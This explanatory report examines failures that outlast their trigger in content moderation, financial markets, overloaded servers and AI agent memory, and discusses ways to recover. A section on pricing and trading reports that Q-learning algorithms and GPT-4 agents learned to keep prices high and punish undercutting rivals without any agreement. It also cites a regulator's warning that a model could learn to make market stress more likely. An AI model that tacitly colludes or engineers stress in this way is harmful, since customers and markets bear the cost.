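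*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data (data produced by other models). It also reports that several studies reduced the problem by keeping real data in the training set and adding synthetic data to it, instead of replacing it. The severity of the remaining loss depends partly on the definition of collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, including the disappearance of rare cases and, at the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone.

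Results from 2026 suggest that the amount of human data also matters. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) showed mathematically that successive models stay within a stable range if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) found that adding synthetic data can produce a wrong ranking in the long run, even though the original labels remain in the dataset.

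After an error, engineers can retrain a moderation filter on labels that people made before it, leaving out the bad labels. This works only if the company has kept the earlier labels and its rules have not changed much since.

### What moderation systems learn from in practice

Real platforms do not normally train a filter only on its own labels. YouTube says that it uses human review to train its automated systems, and that each quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos those systems had flagged.

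But human labels may also depend on the model. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) tested software in which models suggest possible violations to video reviewers, and proposed continually retraining the models on the labels the reviewers submit. If a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, the error returns to the model as a human label. One version had a button for rejecting suggestions. A rejection is clearer evidence of a mistake than a missing label, because a reviewer who leaves no label may not have watched that part of the video.

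Newer designs make errors easier to correct. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a filter that compares each post with a library of past cases and decides by a vote among those that are similar enough. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases, and later ones come from the system's own logs, so a wrong label could spread to similar posts. However, moderators check a sample of the logs from time to time and can correct a stored case without retraining the model. *CoPE* (2025) presents a model that lets a company change its policy without retraining. Changing the policy would fix a mistake in the policy itself, but not necessarily one the model had learned from bad examples.

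No study seems to have measured hysteresis in content moderation. A platform could measure it by training one copy of its filter with the labels from a past spam wave and another without them. Each copy would handle a random half of ordinary posts and retrain on its own decisions. If independent checks of a random sample showed that the copies still differed long after the old labels had dropped out of the training data, the error would be self-sustaining.

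### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

YouTube let its automated systems remove more videos without human review when the pandemic sent its reviewers home in March 2020. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and successful appeals from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore doubled, from about 25 to 50 percent.

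Most of the extra errors probably came from a deliberate choice rather than a false rule the filters had learned. YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy on subjects such as violent extremism and child safety to avoid leaving harmful videos online. A company can reverse such a choice at once. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals and reinstated almost four times as many videos as in the previous quarter, so there is no sign that the appeals system collapsed. However, the shortage of reviewers reduced the supply of human labels for training, and a filter is most likely to learn from its own mistakes when those labels are scarce.

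By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. In a later quarter, YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos after 482,453 appeals, a success rate of 15 percent, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. This suggests that the rise in errors did not last, but it does not show how soon the rise ended. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of errors, because it depends on which creators decide to appeal.

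### Wrongful bans at Meta

In June 2025, Meta admitted that it had wrongly suspended some Facebook groups because of a "technical error". BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* reports that a group with more than 680,000 members was back online and another, with 3.5 million, had been down for a few hours. Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* quotes an August BBC report that tens of thousands of people had been complaining for months about bans on individual accounts, and that Meta often lifted bans when the BBC asked about them. Meta denied a wider problem and did not identify a cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bans continued after the cause was gone.

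A bug in the fourth quarter of that year more than doubled the number of wrong removals for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The rate of mistakes otherwise stayed the same. This is the clearest case of a moderation error that stopped once its cause was gone, but Meta gives no daily figures and does not report whether it restored the wrongly removed content.

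Meta's overall figures also show no lasting rise in errors. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company says that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91 and 92 percent, respectively, by mid-2026. But these figures cover content, not account bans, and an average could hide a false rule that affects only a small group.

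In 2026, users continued to report wrongful account bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who lost accounts with nearly a million followers and whose appeal failed a week later. Meta also restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it again. Repeated bans could mean that an appeal restored the account but left a false rule in place, but the article does not give the reason for the first ban, so the two may have been unrelated. A Meta spokesman said the company's new AI tools made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts The New York Times had asked about. In October, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported further bans without clear explanations, including one on the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement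 against President Trump.

A banned account stays closed until somebody reopens it, so a ban can last without a feedback loop, even after the rule behind it has been dropped. In late 2025, Meta announced that it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not enforcing policies that no longer existed.

A loop could form if the same model decided both a ban and the appeal against it. The model could make the same mistake twice, and the failed appeal would then look like confirmation in the training data. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take over more enforcement, but that people would keep a key role in appeals against account bans. Many users who had written to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, believed that nobody had read their appeals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. The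 Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case But Calls Out Systemic Human Rights Concerns* recommends human review of borderline cases and a chance for users to explain themselves in writing, either of which would add information that the original decision did not have.

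## Trading and pricing algorithms

The best-known crash involving trading algorithms was over in less than half an hour, whereas a wrongful ban can last for months. With pricing algorithms, the concern is that prices could settle at a level that is bad for customers and stay there without a crash.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a large fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

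High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and soon tried to sell them, mostly to one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This also affected the fund's program, because a program that follows volume sells twice as fast when volume doubles, even if the same contracts are just changing hands twice and no new buyer has arrived.

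As other buyers withdrew, the value of buy orders for E-minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level, and the price dropped by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had given traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

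The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time the price hit its low, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising. Because the crash ended before its supposed trigger did, it is not an example of a failure that outlasts its cause.

The loop probably ended so quickly because it had little stored state. The high-frequency traders together held only a few thousand contracts, buyers who had cancelled their orders could place new ones in seconds, and there was no long queue to clear. Outside investors also had money and thought the price was too low, whereas nobody outside an overloaded server profits from ending the overload.

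The trigger is disputed. The fund's order was only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, according to the exchange's response quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010). US authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader who placed large orders that day and cancelled them before they could trade. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. It is also uncertain how much the pause mattered. Many individual shares crashed too, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from those of moments before. Most of the shares were back to normal by about three o'clock without a market-wide pause, although the rebound in futures probably helped.

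### When a halt helps and when it does harm

A halt works if it gives buyers time to return and doesn't make sellers more anxious. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). After major news, traders need time to work out a new price. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second futures pause had worked well but could be too short after such news.

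Trading halts can also spread a problem. On 24 August 2015, a later version of the rule for halting individual shares stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC. A halt in one share makes it harder to value a fund that owns it, so traders may offer less for the fund.

China had a worse experience with trading halts in January 2016. Its new rule paused the whole market for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both limits on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule and said that it had a "magnet effect", meaning that investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices closer to the limits.

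### How falling prices force further sales

Many traders buy with borrowed money, and their lenders may require them to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund buys $1,000 of shares with $200 of its own money and an $800 loan. The lender's margin requirement is 20 percent, meaning that the value of the shares minus the loan must be at least a fifth of the value of the shares.

Suppose a fund holds $1,000 of shares, with $200 of its own money and $800 borrowed, and its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the price falls by 5 percent, the shares are worth $950 and the fund's own money shrinks to $150, so it can hold only $750 of shares. The lender makes a margin call, a demand for more money, and the fund sells $200 of shares to meet it. If every $100 of sales lowers the price by 1 percent, this sale lowers it by another 2 percent. The fund loses $15 more and has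 to sell another $60. Each round of sales is smaller than the one before, and the price ends up about 7.7 percent below where it started.

In a thinner market, where $25 of sales lowers the price by 1 percent, the same 5 percent shock ends in a fall of about 29 percent. The fund is left with $128 of shares.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) calls this a loss spiral. It also describes a margin spiral, in which lenders respond to a thin market by raising the margin requirement. If the lender in the example had asked for 25 percent after the first fall, the fund's $150 would have supported only $600 of shares, so it would have had to sell $350 instead of $200. As evidence that lenders do this, the paper notes that margins rose over several days after the October 1987 stock market crash.

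### Two prices for the same share

A loss spiral makes a crash larger, but the margin spiral can make it last. In a simplified version of the model, investors bring 100 shares to market each day, and each share is worth $100. Traders buy as many as they can and resell them elsewhere before the next morning. For every share they can't buy, the price falls by 20 cents. The traders always have $1,360 of their own.

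On a calm day, lenders require $10 for each share, so the traders could buy 136. They buy all 100, and the price stays at $100. But lenders cannot tell whether a low price means bad news or just a shortage of buyers. For every dollar that the price fell the day before, they require another $2 per share. If *d* is the fall in dollars, it repeats from one day to the next when

*d* = 0.2 × [100 − 1,360/(10 + 2*d*)],

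which simplifies to *d*² − 15*d* + 36 = 0. The solutions are 3 and 12. A third steady state is *d* = 0, where the traders can afford every share.

If a rumour pushes the price down by $2, lenders ask for a margin of $14 a share. The traders can still buy 97 shares, so the price falls by only about 60 cents the next day and soon recovers. If the rumour pushes the price down by $4, the traders can buy only 76 shares, the price falls by $4.89, and lenders raise the margin again. The price settles at $88, where the margin is $34 a share and the traders can afford only 40 shares, and it stays there even after everyone has stopped believing the rumour. The stored state is the margin requirement, which lenders base on the previous day's price.

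| Traders' capital | Can the price stay at $100? | Temporary fall that tips the market | Low price at which it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | No | None needed | $84 |
| $1,140 | Yes | More than $1 | $86 |
| $1,360 | Yes | More than $3 | $88 |
| $1,500 | Yes | More than $5 | $90 |
| $1,600 | Yes | None is enough | None |

The good state disappears when capital drops below $1,000, and the bad one disappears only when capital rises above about $1,560. Between those levels, the market has two steady prices because lenders raise margins when it is already short of buyers. If they always asked for $10 a share, there would be one steady price for each level of capital.

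In a real market, the low price also attracts new buyers. Anyone who can buy at $88 without borrowing makes $12 a share, and these purchases push the price back up. A bad state like this therefore lasts only while such buyers are scarce or too frightened to act.

A similar loop occurred among computer-driven funds in August 2007. Many held the same shares because they followed similar strategies, so when some began selling, the others lost money and sold too. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) compares the returns of one common strategy over those days with a model of simultaneous selling. The funds lost heavily for several days, and then prices largely rebounded. The loop lasted longer than in the flash crash, probably because the funds had large debts to reduce, but it also ended within about a week.

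### The crypto crash of October 2025

Crypto exchanges automate margin calls. When a borrower's own money runs too low, the exchange's software immediately closes, or liquidates, the position. On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

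Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested whether forced sales had caused further forced sales on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade. Garcia Seuma estimated how many dollars of new forced sales each dollar of forced selling produced. The estimate multiplies the effect of each dollar of forced selling on the price by the amount of forced selling that a given price fall set off. The chain would sustain itself if the result were 1 or more, but the estimates never exceeded 0.2.

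A simpler calculation gave a similar answer. Forced sales totaled $733 million, 1.14 times the $644 million in the first half hour. Under the formula for failed tasks that create new tasks, 1/(1 − *a*), this implies a ratio *a* of about 0.12. This estimate is probably too low because it counts all sales in the first half hour as the original shock, including any that earlier sales had forced. The other estimate avoids that problem but averages over periods in which conditions changed quickly.

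A backstop fund on Hyperliquid absorbed about 63 percent of the forced sales, so they never reached the open market. Garcia Seuma expects higher ratios on exchanges without such a fund. The measurement also leaves out the loop between exchanges, where a forced sale on one lowers the price on all of them. The measurement is good evidence that the crash did not sustain itself on Hyperliquid, but it does not show that the whole market was equally safe.

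### How long the order books stayed thin

The price crash was short, but the shortage of buyers and sellers might have lasted longer. An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell, and its depth is the total value of the offers close to the current price. When depth is low, a sale of a given size lowers the price more.

Some of the recovery took only hours. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) describes order books that looked empty for several minutes. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) estimates the effective number of traders supplying offers for an average token, giving less weight to small traders. That number fell from 8.7 to 2.8 at the height of the crash and had risen to 6.9 three hours later.

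Bitcoin trading stayed thin for months after the October 10 crash, although market depth partly recovered. CfC St. Moritz's *Did the October 10 Crash Permanently Reshape Crypto Liquidity?* reports that depth within 1 percent of bitcoin's price fell from between $8 million and $10 million to about $3 million, then settled near $6 million. Amberdata's *The Liquidity That Vanished* counted only offers within 0.1 percent of the price and found $48 million before the crash, $26 million during it and $29 million three months later. The levels differ because the two firms measure depth differently.

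中财网's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026) reports that a year after the crash, bitcoin's depth within 1 percent of the market price was $11.7 million, about 75 percent more than on the day of the crash. Depth had also recovered for ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, but not for a group of smaller coins. The day of the crash is a poor baseline, because depth may already have been falling when it was measured. The increase also may not have lasted, since EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Market Depth Falls Nearly 38%* (2026) reports that by 19 November 2026 bitcoin's depth was nearly 38 percent below its high for the year.

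Thin order books could sustain themselves here because they make prices jump, and jumpy prices make it risky to offer to trade. But the test for a lasting failure requires outside conditions to return to what they had been, and they did not. Cryptonewz (2025) linked the thin trading in November 2025 to investors withdrawing money from crypto funds and to changed expectations about interest rates. Under these different conditions, the market may have had a different normal level. The smaller coins are better candidates for a lasting bad state, although investors may just have lost interest in them.

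### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Almost everyone involved in a crash wants the market to recover, but firms benefit from the high prices they charge. Firms that openly agree to keep prices high break the law in most countries, though learning algorithms might keep them high without any agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms sold similar products and each chose one of 15 prices every round. Their algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-term profits for each action in each situation. Here the situation was the two firms' prices in the previous round. The algorithms tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the ones that had earned the most. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

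The algorithms' prices settled well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, profits in most versions of the experiment were between 70 and 90.

The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both kept prices low for a few rounds before gradually raising them to the old level. This punishment makes undercutting less profitable than keeping the price high. Suppose each firm earns $10 a week at the high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $15 in the first week, but if both then earn $4 a week for the next three weeks, it makes $27 over the four weeks instead of $40.

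The high price was stable, since it survived a push towards a lower one. But no temporary event raised the prices in the first place, so this is not an example of a failure that outlasts its trigger. The algorithms' state is stored in their two learned tables. Replacing both with untrained ones would probably lead to high prices again after enough rounds, so a lasting remedy would have to change how the algorithms learn or what they can observe.

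### Traders that give up too early

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found a similar result for financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders were learning algorithms, each with private information about an asset's value. Traders who compete hard on such information quickly move the price to that value, which leaves them little profit. The algorithms traded more cautiously, made higher profits and left prices less accurate.

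The paper identifies two causes. When other people's trades caused little random noise in the price, the algorithms learned to punish rivals who traded too aggressively, much as in the pricing experiment. When there was a lot of noise, they stayed cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm could underestimate the value of that kind of trade, stop making it, and so never correct the estimate.

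The flaw is a closer match than the punishment to a failure that persists after its trigger is gone. The unlucky loss leaves the algorithm with a low estimate of the trade, and because the algorithm then avoids the trade, the estimate isn't corrected. A moderation filter that never sees the posts it has removed keeps a false rule in the same way, and the remedy is similar. If the trading algorithm kept making occasional random trades, it would eventually correct the estimate, although each one could cost money.

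### How realistic the experiments are

In a typical version of the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to learn their strategies. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need 19 months. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but a strategy that works against a simulated rival may fail against a real one.

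Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* that prices were much closer to competitive levels when algorithms also learned from prices they had not charged, by working out what those prices would have earned. Real firms often know enough about demand to do this. Adding competitors also lowered the score in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, from 85 with two firms to 64 with three and 56 with four.

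In both experiments, the rivals used the same kind of algorithm. Real firms buy different software, change it often and sometimes overrule it, any of which could interrupt a learned pattern. But if many firms buy from one supplier, it is realistic for rivals to use the same kind of algorithm.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in towns with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. An earlier version of the paper reported that the rise began about a year after adoption, which would fit algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers could not see the algorithms, and inferred which stations used them from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices. They also did not observe what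 happened when a station stopped using the software, so it is unknown whether the higher margins would last.

### Language models as sellers and traders

Language models need far less time to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Within 300 rounds, prices were above the competitive level. The instructions did not mention collusion, but small changes in their wording affected how high prices went. The agents wrote themselves notes from round to round, some of which mentioned the danger of a price war. Those notes and the record of past prices are the stored state, so researchers could clear both partway through and see whether prices fell and stayed low.

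Agents from different companies may find it harder to keep prices high. In the 2026 vending competition, three different models agreed on prices, but one soon undercut the others.

The evidence on herding is more reassuring in trading than in the opinion experiments described earlier. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat classic experiments in which people decide whether to trust their own information or follow earlier traders. The models relied more on their own information than people did. But they could be led to follow the crowd when told to maximise profit and following was the profitable choice.

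Traders can act alike without copying one another. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market and warned that agents built on the same model may respond the same way to the same news. The August 2007 losses show how this could matter, since the funds did not need to watch one another to end up holding the same shares.

### What regulators have warned about

Regulators have mostly described hypothetical scenarios rather than actual events. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widely used AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell at the same time under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In a February 2025 speech, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve discussed AI agents that converge on the same trades, and he called the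 scenarios hypothetical in the speech's title.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests.

Such a test could measure whether the market stays down as well as how far it first falls. It would give many simulated firms the same model, shock the market once, restore the original conditions and record whether lenders and buyers returned and prices recovered. To make the test realistic, regulators would need to know which firms rely on the same models and how much those firms have borrowed.

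## What recovery requires

When a stress test shows that a system stays down, its operators need to know how to restore it. They can change the conditions until the bad state no longer exists, or leave the conditions alone and change the stored state enough to move the system across the boundary into its good state.

*It is OK to be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) describes a hypothetical service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. After a failure, it recovers only if requests fall below 500 a second. This implies an amplification factor of two, meaning that each request creates two units of work while the service is failing. At the normal rate of 750 requests a second, the failing service receives 1,500 units of work every second and can do only 1,000.

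### Six ways to bring a system back

The most common remedy for an overloaded service is to cut demand below the recovery threshold, and it helps to cut well below it. Suppose Charapko's service has a backlog of 60,000 units of work. If the operators admit 490 requests a second, these create 980 units of work, which leaves capacity for only 20 units of the backlog each second. Clearing it takes 50 minutes, during which the operators refuse 780,000 requests. If they admit only 250 requests a second, the service can work through 500 units of the backlog each second and clears it in two minutes, after 60,000 refusals. The larger cut refuses far fewer requests in total, provided that the people turned away do not immediately try again.

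Weakening the loop can let a service recover without refusing requests. If a limit on retries lowered the amplification factor from 2 to 1.2, 750 requests would create 900 units of work, and the service would recover. Longer client timeouts can have the same effect. In the model of Alvaro and colleagues, clients wait nine seconds, and two stable states exist only for timeouts between about five and ten seconds, so a slightly longer timeout would remove the bad state. But weakening the loop may require changing other people's software. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, notes that correcting retry behaviour usually means releasing new code.

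Adding capacity also changes the conditions, because it raises both thresholds. The other three remedies change the stored state. Operators can clear it, for example by restarting a server, but they lose whatever it held. They can replace it with a saved clean copy, such as an earlier version of a model, but they lose everything useful the system has learned since. Or they can reverse the changes that led to the failed state.

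The push needed for recovery may be larger than the original trigger. In the earlier market with two steady prices, a rumour that took $4 off a $100 share led to a lasting price of $88. Recovery requires pushing the price up by more than $9, to above $97. An outside buyer could do this by buying, on a single day, 46 of the 60 shares that the traders cannot afford. The next day's margins would then be low enough for the traders to continue the recovery. In other systems, such as a group of agents that leans towards the good option, a smaller push is enough.

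| Remedy | Where it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut demand below the recovery threshold | Model servers, call centres, motorways with ramp meters | Refused or delayed users |
| Weaken the loop | Retry budgets on model servers; automated cars that smooth traffic; a random sample of posts that a filter lets through | Some requests fail sooner; some spam appears |
| Add capacity | Services that can start new servers quickly | Money, and equipment that later stands idle |
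| Clear the stored state | Amazon's stuck lease managers; a chat that went wrong | Unfinished work and useful history |
| Push back past the boundary | Groups of agents; markets short of buyers | Many opposing agents, or money at risk |
| Restore a saved clean copy | Moderation filters with independent labels; an agent's memory | Everything useful since the copy |

Clearing, pushing and restoring leave the system as vulnerable as it was before the trigger. Charapko argues that engineers can accept this vulnerability if they design against common triggers and protect the parts most likely to fail, such as databases.

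### Why the obvious repairs can fail

Engineers usually start by removing the trigger, but this alone may not end the failure. In Charapko's example, requests fall back to 750 a second after a surge ends, but the service still faces up to 1,500 units of work. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend both fixing the trigger, which may otherwise cause the same failure again, and fixing the overload to break the loop.

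Returning to the old settings can fail because those settings allowed both the healthy and the failed state. Huang and colleagues describe a test of a core service at Twitter under peak load. The share of successful requests began to fall about 48 minutes into the test. Engineers cut the load after 83 minutes and again after 106. The load was then more than 20 percent below its level shortly before the peak, but the success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only after a restart.

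The stored state at Twitter was the jobs waiting in memory. The more jobs were waiting, the more time the program spent on garbage collection, which reclaims memory that finished jobs no longer need. This slowed the remaining jobs, so more piled up. During the second cut, the system held over 50 percent more jobs than before the peak, even though fewer were arriving.

Adding capacity won't restore the system if the load is still between its two thresholds. With 30 percent more capacity, Charapko's service could handle 1,300 requests a second in its good state, but its recovery threshold would rise only to 650. At the normal demand of 750 requests a second, it would still be stuck. To be certain of recovery, the operators would need capacity for more than 1,500 requests a second, twice the normal demand.

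Recovery may require less capacity in practice. With 9.5 requests arriving a second, the server modelled by Alvaro and colleagues has two stable states only while its capacity is between about 9.5 and 10.5 requests a second. Increasing capacity from 10 to 10.4 would probably not end the failure, but increasing it to 11 would. The rule based on maximum amplification would have required 38. Operators rarely know how much capacity their own system needs, so they may add servers several times before anything improves.

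Some systems also cannot add capacity fast enough. If a cache that answers 99 percent of requests fails, the database behind it receives 100 times its usual load, and Huang and colleagues doubt that automatic scaling can always keep up. Charapko notes that components that store data are harder to expand quickly than those that do not. New servers also start with empty caches, so at first each one does less useful work than the servers already running.

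### A sequence for recovery

The safest general order is to stop the inflow, identify the stored state, clear or replace it, check that useful output is recovering, and then let demand return in steps. For a service whose servers keep crashing, Google recommends a similar procedure in which engineers fix the trigger, cut traffic to perhaps 1 percent, wait for most of the servers to become healthy, and then raise the load gradually. If the trigger will take hours to fix, they can cut traffic first, but they need to remove the trigger before restoring traffic.

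Operators first need to reduce or stop the inflow, because it would refill whatever they clear. For a server, the inflow is requests, and operators can begin by dropping the least important ones, such as requests for pages that a browser loads in advance. For a moderation filter, it is the filter's own decisions entering the next training set. For a group of agents, it is new messages and notes. For a market, it is orders, which can be stopped by a short pause like the one in futures trading in 2010.

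Operators should identify the stored state before they clear anything, because the right treatment depends on what it is. A restart helps with a full queue by emptying it, but it makes an empty cache worse, because the cache needs filling and the new process starts with nothing stored. Google advises engineers to find the source of a failure before they restart servers, and to try the restart on a few machines first. Clearing the state also destroys evidence, so a copy is worth saving for later study.

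Operators who clear the state have to clear every part that could regenerate the rest. At the help desk, an emptied line would have filled again immediately if everyone still trying to get through had called back. An agent may have copied a mistake into its conversation, its notes and a message to another agent. If the operator deletes only the notes, the agent can recreate them from the conversation.

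The number of answers that reach users before they give up is a better measure of recovery than activity alone. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a failing database received about 20,000 requests a second, three times its normal load, but completed only about 600. For a filter, a better measure is how many of its removals are correct when people check a random sample.

Operators should restore traffic in steps because a crowd of waiting users can act as a new trigger. Starting with a small amount of traffic also lets caches fill. In Charapko's example, the steps can be large up to 500 requests a second because any new disturbance in that range will fade by itself. Between 500 and 750 the service is vulnerable again, so the steps should be smaller. Each step should last longer than the clients' timeout, since retries begin only after that. If the share of retries starts to climb, the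 operators can go back a step before the loop becomes self-sustaining.

Recovery can sometimes be automatic. In the model-server experiments, a proxy that automatically enforced a retry budget restored service, and Basin rescued a simulated server that had already failed. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues that a trapped system cannot shed load by itself and needs outside intervention, which is too strong as a general claim. The proxy and Basin both worked because they limited what reached the overloaded part. A control that depends on that part for its own measurements or commands might well get stuck too.

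### Repairs that cause the next failure

Engineers can draw the wrong lesson from a recovery. In June 2014, a power loss led to a failure of Amazon's SimpleDB database. Its storage servers kept contacting an overloaded locking service and took themselves out of service after several failed attempts. Huang and colleagues report that engineers blamed the slow recovery on the servers giving up too soon and decided that the servers should keep retrying. With unlimited retries, no level of load is safe. In September 2015, Amazon's DynamoDB database had a similar failure in which storage servers did not back off.

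Spotify had two such failures in 2013. After the first, engineers added more detailed logging of failed requests to understand the retries. During the second, this logging added work to each retry, which strengthened the loop. The logging was a sensible response to the first failure, but nobody had worked out how it would behave during an overload. Any lasting repair therefore needs the same tests as the original system.

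### What stays behind after an AI component is switched off

Switching off an AI system stops new output but does not undo the effects of earlier output. On X, people who turned off the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. A model's text may already be in another model's training data, and other agents may have saved its messages. In these cases, the AI system is the trigger, but the state is stored outside it.

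A short shutdown is sometimes enough. If the invented ticket platform switched off its spam filter for one ordinary week, users would see the posts again and label them correctly, providing the missing evidence, so the next version of the filter would drop the false rule. The shutdown would not bring back people who had stopped posting.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether undoing a change to an AI agent's instructions also undoes the change in its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and began with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be brief and decisive, and gave the agent a series of requests from users who valued speed and confidence. The agent could save these interactions to its memory. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memory.

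A larger model scored the agent's answers to five difficult tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The score for decisive, unqualified answers was 2.0 with the original instructions and no memory, and 7.0 after the change. With the original instructions restored, it fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two thirds.

The experiment clearly shows that memory can keep influencing an agent after its instructions return to normal. It is weaker evidence that the temporary instructions caused the lasting change, because the users in the memory phase had asked for speed. An agent with careful instructions might have saved the same preferences and become more decisive too, but Tallam did not test one. The experiment was also small and used one family of models. It also does not show a sustaining loop, because a saved preference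 can simply stay in memory until somebody deletes it.

A system may also be unable to recover because it has discarded information. In *CrystalMem*, Wu and Huang (2026) studied agents that store past experience in a memory limited by the space a cloud provider allows. They reduced the space in steps from 100 percent to 25 percent, then restored it to 100 percent. With four common ways of managing memory, the agents regained only 71 to 89 percent of their original performance.

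This "memory hysteresis", as Wu and Huang call it, is closer to permanent loss. The agents deleted or compressed memories to save space, and the lost information stayed missing without the help of a feedback loop. For methods that keep or delete each memory whole, the paper proves that the expected loss is at least the sum of each deleted memory's value multiplied by the chance that the agent does not encounter the same information again. If an agent deletes 100 memories worth 0.1 percentage points each, and has a 20 percent chance of encountering the information in each one again, the expected loss is at least 8 points.

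The remedy, CrystalMem, keeps a small trace of each memory and uses it to rebuild the full version when space returns. It checks each rebuilt memory against facts saved earlier, because a language model might invent details. Performance returned to 98 percent with this method. An ordinary backup made before space was cut would also work if cheaper storage were available.

These two experiments suggest that developers should save an agent's instructions, memory and files at the same moment, before anything goes wrong, since restoring only one can leave it inconsistent with the rest. Developers should also record which system produced each memory or training label. Without that record, they may have to discard everything from the period of the failure to remove a faulty component's influence, including work that people still need.

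### Testing for a failure that lasts

An ordinary load test raises demand until the system breaks, but finding hysteresis also requires lowering demand again. Google recommends observing how a component returns to normal load after going far past its limit, and how far the load must drop before it stabilises. Each step should last longer than the backlog takes to clear, or a system that is only slow to recover will appear to have separate thresholds for failure and recovery. Google also suggests comparing a gradual rise in load with a sudden one, because a gradual rise gives caches time to fill.

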